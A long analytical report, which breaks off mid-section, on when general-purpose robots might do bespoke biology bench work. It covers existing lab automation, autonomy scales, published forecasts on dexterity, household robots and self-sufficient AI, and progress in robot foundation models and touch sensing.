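# When Robots Could Do General Laboratory Work in Biology, and How Faster Robotics Progress Would Change the Date

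## What general-purpose laboratory automation means

General-purpose laboratory automation means robots that can carry out varied procedures at a biology bench, including unfamiliar ones, without being engineered or programmed by hand for each one. Biologists already own many robots, but nearly all of them do much narrower work. In a blog post on lab automation, Andrew Carroll gives an example of work these robots don't do. In the first year of his PhD on plants, he cycled to a Whole Foods, bought a fresh coconut, cracked it open in the laboratory, filtered the water and used it in a protocol.

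His adviser had suggested watching a plant cell rebuild its wall after losing it, using a labelled protein and a dye that sticks to carbohydrates. Losing the wall stresses a plant cell, and if the stress is severe, its effects are mostly what the researcher sees. Coconut water contains cytokinins, plant hormones that help the naked cells recover. Nobody knows what all of them are or how they work, but harsh processing ruins them, so the coconut had to be fresh.

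That is a bespoke task, meaning a laboratory procedure that someone does a few times, often adapting it along the way, and for which no dedicated machine or script exists. Carroll did many of these during his PhD, including freezing samples under high pressure for electron microscopy, crossing *Arabidopsis* plants, and using a fluorimeter to profile fabric dyes. If every laboratory procedure were ranked by how often people run it, a few very common ones, such as copying DNA and cloning genes, would come first, followed by a very long list of rare ones. Carroll calls these rare procedures the long tail, and he expects robots to be able to do them only around the time they can do skilled trades such as plumbing. He adds that a machine to do all his cloning would not have freed him from laboratory work, because he would have spent the saved hours at the microscope.

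Groth and Cox (2017), in *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research*, give a crude measure of how often research needs methods that automated laboratories don't offer. They ran two text-mining programs over 1,628 papers, looking for methods that two companies with remotely run automated laboratories offered or were about to offer. Between 86% and 89% of the papers used at least one such method. Papers in which every detected method was on the companies' list made up 3% of the total by one program's count and less than 0.05% by the other's. Groth and Cox think 3% is too low, with some reason, because their software counted words like "observation" and "mortality" as methods that no robot offers. But papers also leave out small steps that any trained researcher knows, and a robot would have to do those too, so the count could overstate what robots can do. The companies'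 list also dates from March 2017. The exact figures are unreliable, but far more papers used at least one listed method than used only listed methods, and that would remain true even if the counts were off by a good deal.

Forecasters care when robots will be able to do the long tail of lab tasks because manual work limits how fast biologists can test ideas, and because the need for manual skill keeps some dangerous work out of reach of untrained people. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, warns in Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable goals. A robot with a technician's manual skill would remove another obstacle for them.

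### The machines laboratories already have

A drug screen shows what the existing kinds of automation do. *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* (Mahajan, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory testing 10,000 compounds to find which ones kill cancer cells. Testing each at eight concentrations takes 80,000 wells, the small cups in a plastic plate. Each well holds cells and receives between 1 and 8 microlitres of compound. The plates then spend 48 hours in an incubator. Next, each well gets 10 microlitres of a reagent that shows whether its cells are alive. After four more hours of incubation, the plates go to a reader that measures the result.

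A liquid handler does the pipetting. It is a specialised machine, meaning one built for a single class of operations, and it moves set volumes between tubes and plates thousands of times. Someone first has to program every transfer, tune the speeds and delays to the liquid (water is easy, glycerol is hard) and specify the exact position and shape of every plate on the deck. The handler then does its part of the screen very well, but it isn't connected to the incubator. At 384 wells to a plate, the screen fills 209 plates, and each has to go from the handler to the incubator, back to the handler, to the incubator again and then to the reader. With a liquid handler alone, a person has to make all of these plate moves, more than 800 in total.

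A robot arm can take over carrying plates between instruments. The model Mahajan describes, the UR5, reaches about 850 millimetres, lifts five kilograms and costs roughly $25,000 to $35,000. With a suitable gripper it can open an incubator door, take out a plate and set it down on the next instrument, and on a wheeled base it can serve instruments across a room. People still have to prepare the room so that the robot can locate the instruments. Carnegie Mellon University students report on their project page, *System implementation*, that their mobile arm finished four of five complete plate-carrying runs on 20 November 2026. It found its stations using printed markers the students had attached to them.

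An integrated work cell combines several instruments with a robotic arm and scheduling software. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) defines it by its robotic transport and its "defined pipelines". A work cell could run the whole drug screen overnight, including every transfer, but a person designs the pipeline, keeps the cell stocked with tips and plates, and interprets the results. If next week's experiment needs a step that no instrument in the cell performs, a person does that step or an engineer rebuilds the cell.

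Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, use the term "cloud laboratory" only for a facility that runs experiments from detailed commands its subscribers send as code. A researcher would write the screen as a script and get data back without touching the plates. The work is not fully automated, because technicians do whatever is too hard to automate or not worth the trouble, working as much like robots as they can. They may still carry plates to the incubator by hand. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Transcend the LAB* openly advertises "both automated and manual techniques". The Guardian reported in 2022 that Carnegie Mellon's planned cloud laboratory would have half a dozen technicians and no scientists on site.

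A self-driving laboratory automates a different part of the work, the choice of what to do next. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the term for laboratories where software selects experiments and interprets their results in a closed loop "within a defined experimental domain". His group built an early one, Eve, reported in 2015, to look for compounds that would block a malaria enzyme. Eve tested part of a library, fitted a statistical model relating the compounds' structures to their effects, and used the model to pick the next batch, whereas the drug screen above would test all 10,000 compounds. The types of automation can also be combined. In a 2024 enzyme-engineering project that Tobias and Wahab describe, a university group's software chose the experiments, and work cells in a commercial cloud laboratory ran them.

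People also have to step in at the A-Lab in Berkeley, a self-driving laboratory for materials, where a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the run. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a graduate student then gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. Fox and Martens report that autonomous platforms across the field can fail because of clogs, precipitates and contamination, which experienced technicians handle routinely.

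### The autonomy scale, and what it leaves out

Engineers usually rate how advanced an automated laboratory is on a scale from 0 to 5. Beal and Rogers adapted this scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation in *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (2020), with the scientist as the driver and the laboratory as the vehicle.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What people still do |
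|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Essentially nothing | Essentially all the work |
| 1 | Investigator assistance | One laborious task, such as pipetting | Set up each task with care |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Checks its own operation for likely problems, or fills in details of an abstract plan | Connect the steps and direct the work |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Runs several cycles of design, building and testing | Deal with anomalies and finished batches |
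| 4 | Highly autonomous investigation | Carries out all protocols and routine analysis | Judge results against the goals and adjust plans |
| 5 | Machine investigator | Runs the whole investigation | Set goals and receive results |

In 2020, Beal and Rogers rated most work in most laboratories at Level 0. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*, describes that field as moving from Levels 1 and 2 towards Levels 3 and 4, with Level 5 not yet reached.

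The single scale mixes two different achievements, doing experiments and choosing them. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science* (Tom, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits it into two axes, which Tobias and Wahab set out. On the hardware axis, people do everything by hand at 0. A single task is automated at 1 and a workflow at 2, and at 3 the laboratory needs people only for restocking, resetting and maintenance. On the software axis, people make all the decisions at 0. A computer selects the experiments for one cycle at 1 and over repeated cycles at 2, and at 3 it also decides which variables and values are worth exploring. The two scores combine into an overall level. Level 4 requires at least a 2 on both axes, and Level 5 requires a 3 on both.

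Level numbers mean different things in different papers. Fox and Martens use their own 0-to-5 scale, on which Level 3 means a remotely operated laboratory where people still choose the experiments. Beal and Rogers would give a laboratory a 3 only if the machine closed the loop itself. An announcement of a "Level 3" facility could mean either.

These levels do not measure how many different procedures a machine can do, so Beal and Rogers treat scope as a separate dimension. The distinction matters because machines have long reached high levels while doing very narrow work. Tobias and Wahab judge that a system published in 1988 met the criteria for Level 3. It optimised reactions between one acid and various drug molecules by adjusting the quantity of acid or the reaction time. Adam, the robot that King's group reported in 2009, counts as Level 4. It found three yeast genes for an enzyme whose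 genes nobody had identified. Its makers supplied a detailed logical model of yeast metabolism and a collection of strains with particular genes missing, and Adam's bench work consisted of growing yeast in varied media and measuring the growth. Beal and Rogers compare such systems to self-driving cars on a closed test course.

A humanoid robot can also be limited to specialised work. Tobias and Wahab list one with arms, pipettes and a microscope that tested 143 ways of culturing retinal cells in 111 days and improved production by 88%. Keeping mammalian cells alive and uncontaminated is impressive, but the robot was running one protocol with different settings. *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research* (Hatakeyama-Sato, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the usual limit of specialised systems, while the procedures of basic research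 keep changing. Tobias told Pharmaceutical Technology that some developers may be approaching Level 5, but also that autonomous laboratories have limited use for non-routine work because reprogramming them takes too long.

A general-purpose robot could also receive a low rating. A robot that could carry out any written protocol as well as a good technician, but left every scientific decision to people, would be general-purpose in the sense used here. It would score 0 for software, though, so its overall rating would be about Level 2, well below Adam's.

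### Three events to date

Because the autonomy levels cannot serve as end points for a forecast, this report uses the three that follow. They are working definitions, and someone with different purposes could reasonably choose others.

The capability stage runs from now until a robot somewhere completes unfamiliar protocols from a fixed test set, in an unmodified laboratory, at a trained technician's success rate. "Unfamiliar" means that the developers have not trained or tuned the robot on those protocols, and fixing the set in advance stops anyone from choosing tasks to suit the machine. The robot is compared with technicians attempting the same protocols, rather than with perfection, because people also fail at the bench. "Unmodified" rules out special racks, instruments rebuilt for robotic access and even printed markers. This condition is strict because the main alternative to a general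 robot is to standardise the laboratory around the machine. Hatakeyama-Sato and colleagues doubt that standardisation can ever cover all research, partly because new techniques tend to begin on one-off equipment. The test does not measure speed, so a slow robot can pass it and still be too expensive to use.

Cost is considered in the product stage, which lasts from that first success until an ordinary laboratory, meaning one with no automation engineers on staff, can buy or rent such a robot, with support, at a competitive price. The price is competitive if a finished task costs no more than it would with a technician, counting failed attempts and the time people spend supervising the robot. Companies may well sell robots that can do some bespoke tasks before any robot passes the capability test, but those sales would not make the product date earlier.

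The adoption stage begins with the first sale of the qualifying product and ends when such robots do a quarter of bespoke bench hours. These hours are best counted as the time a technician would have needed, because counting the robot's own time would give slower robots a larger share. Work that specialised machines already do is excluded. If a laboratory sends all its cloning to a work cell and spends the saved hours at the microscope, as Carroll says he would have done, it has adopted a good deal of automation without changing the share of bespoke hours done by general-purpose robots.

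## Published estimates and the event each one dates

Nobody appears to have published a probability distribution for any of these three events. Forecasters have instead estimated dates for related events: humanoid robots in laboratories, robot hands as good as a person's, household robots that can do any chore, and AI systems that could survive without people. Some of these could come before a robot passes the capability test, and others long after it. Two people can therefore give dates decades apart for different events and still agree on when robots could do general laboratory work.

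### Predictions about laboratories

The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from Michelle Lee, who founded and runs Medra, a Bay Area company that wants robots to work with ordinary laboratory instruments. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (June 2026), she said Medra would switch to humanoid robots in three years, or around mid-2029. She said the hardware isn't good enough yet, but she expects it to become a commodity.

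The interviewer described this plan to Ken Goldberg, a professor of robotics at Berkeley, who called it "science fiction". Laboratory workers handle crystals, delicate materials and live animals, and Goldberg said roboticists don't understand how to replicate human dexterity and are "not even close". When the interviewer pressed Michelle Lee, she said she hadn't meant that humanoids would match every human movement in three years. She estimated five to ten years for full human dexterity, or 2031 to 2036, and said this put her closer to Goldberg. Goldberg named no year, though, so "not even close" could mean ten years or fifty.

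Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, objected to the focus on humanoids. He said a humanoid body only carries hands to where they are needed, and an arm hanging from the ceiling would work just as well if it had a good enough hand. If he is right, the 2029 date has little to do with bench work, because Medra could put a humanoid at every bench that year without getting any closer to passing the capability test.

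The later date, 2031 to 2036, belongs to the capability stage, though full human dexterity is more than the test requires. Nautilus gives mouse brain surgery as an example of hard bench work, in which the surgeon has to adjust to small differences between skulls. A robot might pass a test made up mostly of pipetting, dissection and cell culture without being able to do such surgery. But dexterity alone wouldn't be enough, because a technician also has to notice when a step has gone wrong. Michelle Lee benefits if people believe capable robots are near, and she gave these numbers in conversation, without a detailed argument. Lepora has spent years developing touch sensors, so he has a professional stake in the dispute over whether robots need them.

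Carroll gives no year in his comparison with plumbing. He expects most long-tail tasks to be automated around the same time as the skilled trades or later, because automation moves down the list of protocols in order of value. Engineering a machine for a procedure is worthwhile when people run the procedure on a vast scale, and rare procedures never reach that scale. He thinks AI that helps design experiments will speed up this progression without changing what kind of task gets automated. He deliberately predicts only the order, since predictions that AI can't do something have a poor record.

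An order still constrains dates. If long-tail laboratory work never comes before the trades, the chance that robots are doing it by a given year can't be higher than the chance that they are doing the trades by then. Somebody who gave robot plumbers and electricians a 30% chance by 2035 (a made-up figure) could give laboratory robots 30% at most. The order doesn't limit how much later the laboratory robots could arrive, so they could come in the same year as the plumbers or forty years afterward. The word "around" also loosens the constraint by however many years one reads into it. Carroll is talking about widespread automation, which is adoption, so a single robot could pass the capability test before either kind of work is widely automated.

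The order could also be wrong. A laboratory has good light, flat floors and mostly standard plasticware, while a robot plumber would have to work under a different sink every day. But a plumber can usually see a leaking joint at once, while a biologist may not find out for days that somebody mishandled the cells. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, went further than Carroll at a 2026 conference on precision medicine and predicted fully robotic wet laboratories with "full lights out operation", meaning with nobody in the room. According to Prabhune's *OpenAI Co-Founder Predicts “Full Lights Out Operations” for Future Wet Labs*, his evidence was that an unreleased model had taken 12 hours to solve a quantum physics problem that physicists had spent a year on, and that models can learn the "language" of DNA and proteins. Neither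 point is about handling objects. A company could also build a lights-out laboratory from fixed work cells that run a few assays and do no bespoke tasks. Vinod Khosla, an investor who spoke at the same event, said he doesn't imagine a laboratory with humans in it. In SynBioBeta's *Redesigning Synthetic Biology with Automation*, the chief executive of the robot maker Trilobio answers "Yes" when asked whether biologists will one day not know how to pipette. None of these three predictions has a date, so no observation in any particular year could show them to be wrong.

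Two organisations give years for changes in how laboratories work. Charles River, which sells contract research services, writes that by 2036 the traditional wet laboratory will look almost unrecognisable and scientists will spend less time pipetting. More liquid handlers and work cells could fulfil that prediction without any general-purpose robot. The Institute of Science Tokyo opened a laboratory in April 2026 with ten robots that pipette, grow cells in plates and move containers in and out of temperature-controlled equipment, according to the Japanese column *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*. *Laboratorio autónomo con robots* (Parolari, 2026) reports that the institute hopes to have about 2,000 robots by 2040, which would require doubling the number about every 22 months. The column also cites a Nature article in which the researcher in charge hopes for thousands of robots by 2040 or 2050, so even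 the project's leader allows a ten-year range. Japan's government has a much larger target of 10 million AI robots by 2040, which *Japan Targets 10 Million AI Robots by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) connects with labour shortages. Targets like these show what an institution wants to fund, and the number of robots doesn't show how many different tasks they can do.

Academic reviewers are more cautious about the near term. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues expect the practical course for their field to be hybrid laboratories, where AI makes decisions under continued human oversight. They give no date for full autonomy. In *Heuristics for lab robotics*, Mahajan argues that engineers could already automate most protocols but that it often isn't worth the trouble. Slow adoption of laboratory robots would therefore be weak evidence about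 what they can do.

### Predictions about hands and household robots

The most definite prediction of slow progress is about robot hands in general. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeats the forecast he first made in March 2025 that deployable dexterity will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Rodney Brooks started building humanoids at MIT in 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies to factories. He thinks today's developers are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. He also points out that their videos mostly show slow pinch grasps, and that people remotely operate the robots when companies demonstrate manipulation in person.

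Brooks's wording allows for deployed hands to improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic next to human ones. Because he writes "deployable", his forecast is also closer to the product stage than to a first laboratory success. A robot with clumsy hands might pass the capability test if most protocols turn out to need only a few kinds of grip.

Brooks has scored his 2018 predictions every year and finds that he was a little too optimistic overall. Other experts have been too pessimistic. The roboticist Benjie Holson picked a set of tasks that he thought robots couldn't do with current methods, including turning a sock inside out and peeling an orange without tools, and expected some of them to take a year or more. Nautilus reports that the startup Physical Intelligence did them all in three months.

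Crowd forecasts for household robots show how much the date depends on the choice of event. In November 2025, 18 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of July 2041 for when the public will be able to buy a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy without help (*When will there be a robot available for sale*, 2024). On the same website, 53 forecasters gave a median of August 2032 for the development of a reliable and general household robot. The middle half of their combined distribution ran from April 2029 to June 2038, which is a narrower range than an 80% interval. Much of the nine-year gap between the medians must come from the difference between developing a robot somewhere and selling one that parents can trust with an infant.

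Other questions on the site are about sales and prices. Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) specifies a price below $1,000, and 33 forecasters put the date at July 2032. The median forecast for when Tesla's humanoids will reach American consumers was May 2029, from 161 forecasters (Metaculus, 2024). Forecasters answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) estimated that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. Together with the 2032 median, this suggests that forecasters expect companies to sell millions of household humanoids before anyone has a reliable general one. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and their members differed. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the first sale of a humanoid as a sign that the capability stage is over.

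In a survey of more than 200 robot developers and industrial designers by the design firm StudioRed, 53.7% thought that within five years robots would be able to adjust to new tasks and environments "without constant human control" (Robotics and Automation News, September 2025). A robot that needed help every ten minutes could meet that description. The respondents make their living from robots, which may make them more optimistic.

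In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, professional forecasters considering jobs for labourers and movers up to 2035 disagree about the near term. One describes humanoid robots as experimental, expensive and limited in speed, with immature perception and dexterity, while another expects real effects soon. A third notes that replacing seven million jobs would take a great many robots, however good they were.

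The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, asked them to estimate the probability of a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030. In a version quoted on Bayesian Investor, a blog by one of the institute's superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), robots can assist in any home or factory in the world. The average expert gave the scenario a 23% chance (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and the blogger gave it 49%. Both probabilities are for the whole scenario, in which AI also writes prize-worthy books and surpasses freelance software engineers, not for the robots alone.

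The other result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which dates the arrival of AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, a median year of 2050. This implies only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Superforecasters gave a median year of 2047. AI could meet this definition without doing any physical laboratory work, and a robot could pass the laboratory test while AI still fell short in law or management. The institute asked about robotics in a separate round.

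### AI that needs no humans

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when "self-sufficient AI" will arrive, which is a much more demanding event. They use the term to mean AI systems and machines that could keep growing their own population if every human died. These would have to run power plants, mine quartz, make chips and repair their own robots. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the probability below 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

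Cotra expects people to automate software and physical work in parallel, and AI to become much more intelligent. She thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. If a task depends on tacit knowledge, companies can train AI on it where that is profitable, and a generally capable system can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes.

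Timothy Lee is skeptical about robot hardware because human hands have many touch sensors and very fine control, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repair after a few days. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. He bases this mainly on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which spread more slowly than he had expected.

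If robots could maintain a whole industrial economy by the mid-2030s, at least some of them could almost certainly carry out a biology protocol. Cotra's forecast therefore implies a better-than-even chance that robots will pass the capability test within about ten years, and probably before self-sufficiency. However, her estimate includes a second route to self-sufficiency, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory research that leads to tiny self-replicating machines. People could do the bench work for that research, at least at first, so some of her probability doesn't depend on skilled robots.

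Timothy Lee's late date implies much less about when laboratory robots will arrive. His median of fifty years is for self-sufficiency, which would fail if robots needed people for 1% of the work, such as a repair at one mine in Chile. A laboratory could give robots most of its bench hours and keep a technician for that 1%, which is the kind of arrangement he expects across the economy. He also thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines around them, perhaps with bigger knobs. Such robots would not pass the capability test, which requires an unmodified laboratory, but they could be very useful to biologists. So he could consistently expect good laboratory robots decades before his median date, though he gives no date for them.

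### What remains after matching the events

| Estimate | Event | Date | Nearest stage | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle Lee, in Nautilus | Medra switches to humanoids | About 2029 | None; a company's plan | Hardware will become a commodity |
| Michelle Lee, in Nautilus | Full human dexterity | 2031 to 2036 | Capability, with a harder test | Expects the field to solve touch soon |
| Brooks | Deployed hands stop being "pathetic" | After 2036 | Product | Wrong data and training; slow demonstrations |
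| Survey in Robotics and Automation News | Robots adjust to new tasks | By 2030, according to 53.7% | Capability, with an easier test | Developers' opinions |
| Metaculus | Reliable general household robot | August 2032 | Capability, in homes | Median of 53 forecasters |
| Metaculus | Nappy-changing robot on sale | July 2041 | Product, in homes | Median of 18 forecasters |
| Carroll | Robots do most long-tail laboratory tasks | Around or after skilled trades | Adoption | Rare tasks don't repay engineering |
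| Brockman, in Prabhune | Lights-out wet laboratories | None | Unclear | Progress of AI models in science |
| Charles River | Wet laboratories almost unrecognisable | 2036 | Adoption, including specialised machines | Current trends in automation |
| Tokyo institute, in Parolari | 2,000 robots in one laboratory | 2040 | Adoption at one site | A target |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Over 50% within 10 years | Beyond all three | Rapid gains in AI and parallel automation |
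| Timothy Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years | Beyond all three | Hands, repairs and slow scaling |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms professionals at non-physical work | 2050 for experts, if before 2100 | None | Median of an expert panel |

The estimates closest to the capability stage come from Michelle Lee, the developers and Metaculus, and fall between about 2030 and 2036. These dates are close, but they are for different events, which range from robots that need some supervision to robots with the full dexterity of a person, and none of the events is a test on unfamiliar protocols.

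Michelle Lee's and Brooks's estimates can be partly reconciled. Both would be right if a research robot reached human dexterity in 2035 and companies needed several years to make it deployable. If a research robot reached it in 2031, Brooks could be right only if deployment took more than five years. But Brooks gives no latest date, so he might expect good robot hands in 2040 or in 2070, and the two estimates could be very far apart.

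Forecasters also disagree when the event is practically the same. In December 2025, Manifold's market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave a 49% chance of such a robot before 2030. The Metaculus distribution from a month earlier implies about 30%, using linear interpolation between its April 2029 and August 2032 points. This gap of 19 percentage points is much smaller than the differences between forecasts of different events.

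Cotra and Timothy Lee were answering the same question, so matching estimates by event doesn't reduce their disagreement. They disagree about whether better AI can make up for poor robot bodies, and about how long it takes to go from one working machine to very many. The first disagreement bears directly on the capability stage, while the second bears mostly on the later stages, and a laboratory needs far fewer robots than an economy without people would. None of these forecasters estimates when general-purpose robots will do a quarter, or any other share, of bespoke bench hours, so there is hardly anything to compare on adoption.

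## How well robots handle unfamiliar objects and tasks

Whether better AI can make up for poor robot bodies depends largely on robot foundation models. These are large neural networks, trained on many robots and tasks, that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Robots running the best models can fold unfamiliar clothes in unfamiliar homes. For most harder jobs, developers still have to record demonstrations and train the model on them, which the capability test doesn't allow.

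### How a robot foundation model works

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained on several tasks, one of which looks a little like bench work. In that task, the robot picks up a syringe, draws liquid from one tube, injects it into another and throws the syringe away.

The researchers started with a vision-language model, a network that already relates pictures to words, and trained it on 20,854 hours of video, mostly from cameras that people wore while working in places like homes, shops and factories. Software estimated the camera's position and the positions of 21 points on each hand. The researchers converted these positions into data a robot can use, namely how far the wrist had moved and turned, and the angles that would put the 22 joints of a robot hand into the same pose. The network learned to predict the next stretch of movement from an image and a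 description of the task.

Human hands and robot hands differ, so the researchers also recorded people and a robot doing the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras. This took about 50 hours of human work and four hours of robot work, with people controlling the robot remotely. Finally, the researchers used 100 remote-controlled demonstrations of the syringe task.

While the robot works, the network receives images from cameras on the robot's head and each wrist, along with the instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints. The network outputs a short series of movements, the robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new images. If a tube has shifted, the next movements can adjust to its new position. Nobody has to write a rule for shifted tubes, but the network will adjust well only if its training covered something similar enough.

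Other developers rely more on robot data. Physical Intelligence, the startup that tried Benjie Holson's dexterity tasks, trained its first general model on web data, public robot datasets and its own recordings from eight robots. In November 2025 the company added a method that lets its robots learn from the results of their own attempts.

### Epoch AI's assessment

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assesses what robots could do without human control in early 2026. For each of 14 tasks, Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot of any shape and asked how often it succeeded, how fast it was compared with a person, what it cost and whether it could cope with new objects and places, which they call transfer. They then put each task into one of five categories.

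| Category | What robots have shown | Manipulation tasks | Navigation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | None |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
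| Validated in lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area or scope | None | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking and placing varied items | Manoeuvring underwater |

Only one of the 11 manipulation tasks had reached commercial use, while all three navigation tasks had at least reached pilots. Navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Warehouse picking, the commercial manipulation task, has a big advantage over the others because companies can design the warehouse around the robot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse-picking robots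 succeed more than 99% of the time. One of these robots, Boston Dynamics' Stretch, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000.

Success rates elsewhere depended heavily on the object. Physical Intelligence reported 95% for folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans. In a study of rigid connectors, such as USB and HDMI plugs, a robot inserted all of them but took 27 seconds per connector. No robot had tried this in the cramped inside of a PC case. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain don't regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

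Rivière and Denain regard transfer to new tasks and settings as the main obstacle. Most demonstrations show a robot that developers have tuned for one task in one setting, and they advise readers not to assume that it could do anything else. Laundry and tidying were exceptions. One of Physical Intelligence's models folded 50 new items in a new home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, could tidy bedrooms in other homes, though often not on the first try.

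Of these tasks, cooking has the most in common with bespoke bench work. Rivière and Denain asked whether a robot could make a few simple dishes and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. No robot had attempted this. They add that cooking is hard because the timing makes errors impossible to undo, which is also true of many biology protocols. A robot that can't yet adapt from spaghetti bolognese to carbonara probably can't switch between cell-staining protocols without retraining.

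### The tasks that fell in three months

Holson published his challenges in September 2025. He says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he expected robots to complete some of the easiest within a month or two, the silver and gold ones in the following six months, and the hardest in a year to 18 months. By late December, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15.

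Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes gold-medal solutions in three of Holson's five categories, so the Nautilus account, in which the company completed all of his tasks, overstates the result. The robot couldn't hang up an inside-out dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. It also couldn't peel an orange without a tool, and the company didn't count the version with one.

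Still, the robot surprisingly managed to spread peanut butter, turn a sock inside out and unlock a door with a key, and most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. The company repeated the test with a standard vision-language model that had no earlier robot training. That model failed at every task and got 9% of the way through on average. Most of the robot's skill evidently came from its earlier training on other tasks, and a general-purpose robot would need to carry skills over in this way.

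However, the robot succeeded only 52% of the time on average, and Physical Intelligence had trained it for each task. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Holson says the robot might not work with a different table, lighting and sock.

The results led Holson to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six, which from early 2026 means 2032 or later. He changed it because he had expected even a plausible demonstration of something useful in a home to take much longer. His forecast is for a robot that people can buy, so it refers to the product stage, and he gives no upper limit.

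### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Holson had picked several of the tasks because he thought they needed force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robot has no force sensing, but its ordinary cameras, including some on the wrists close to the grippers, show the rubber on its fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread. The network can apparently judge force well enough from these images. Nautilus quotes Holson's conclusion that if vision keeps being good enough, useful manipulation becomes "a data collection problem—not an invention problem." This matters for the capability stage because companies can speed up data collection by spending more, but they can't plan when an invention will happen.

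Nathan Lepora, the Bristol roboticist, accepts that the demonstrations are impressive but says that relying entirely on vision "is not a safe bet". He points out that people could hardly do anything without touch, and he suspects that vision may reach diminishing returns. He also says he hasn't seen these robots do proper tool use. It isn't clear what he would count as proper, since spreading peanut butter with a knife is tool use of a kind, and Zheng and colleagues' robot picked up fruit with tongs.

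Some bench work supports Lepora's position. Grace Chahyadinata, a Harvard graduate student who has performed brain surgery on hundreds of mice, told Nautilus that she adjusts to what she feels as well as what she sees, and that the surgery would be hard by sight alone. A camera's view of the contact may also be blocked, for instance when a pipette tip reaches the bottom of an opaque tube.

Touch has been hard to add. Touch sensors are more expensive and delicate than cameras, and the web has billions of photographs but no comparable collection of touch recordings. According to Nautilus, none of the major robot foundation models released through 2024 used touch.

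*Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a system unveiled in January 2026 that uses both touch and vision. Sensors in each fingertip detect forces as small as three grams, which Figure compares to the weight of a paperclip, and cameras in the palms show objects that the hand blocks from the head's view. A neural network combines these inputs to set the position of every joint 200 times a second, and a faster network handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. In Figure's videos, the robot unscrews a bottle cap, takes a single pill out of an organiser, picks metal parts out of a cluttered box and pushes exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe.

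Figure says these tasks were beyond robots that rely on vision alone, but it gives no success rates and doesn't compare the robot with and without touch. Figure also introduced the palm cameras and fingertip sensors together, so either could account for the improvement. Zheng and colleagues' robot unscrewed bottle caps and used a syringe without any touch readings. The syringe scoring only required the robot to draw up some liquid and push it out, but a biologist usually needs a particular volume.

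So robots can do more without touch than Holson expected, and nobody has shown where the limit is. If bench work needs touch, the capability stage will take longer, because developers will have to collect touch data almost from scratch. Some have started collecting it. *Ego2Real* (2026), from November, trains two-handed skills on human demonstrations that record touch as well as video.

### How far more data goes

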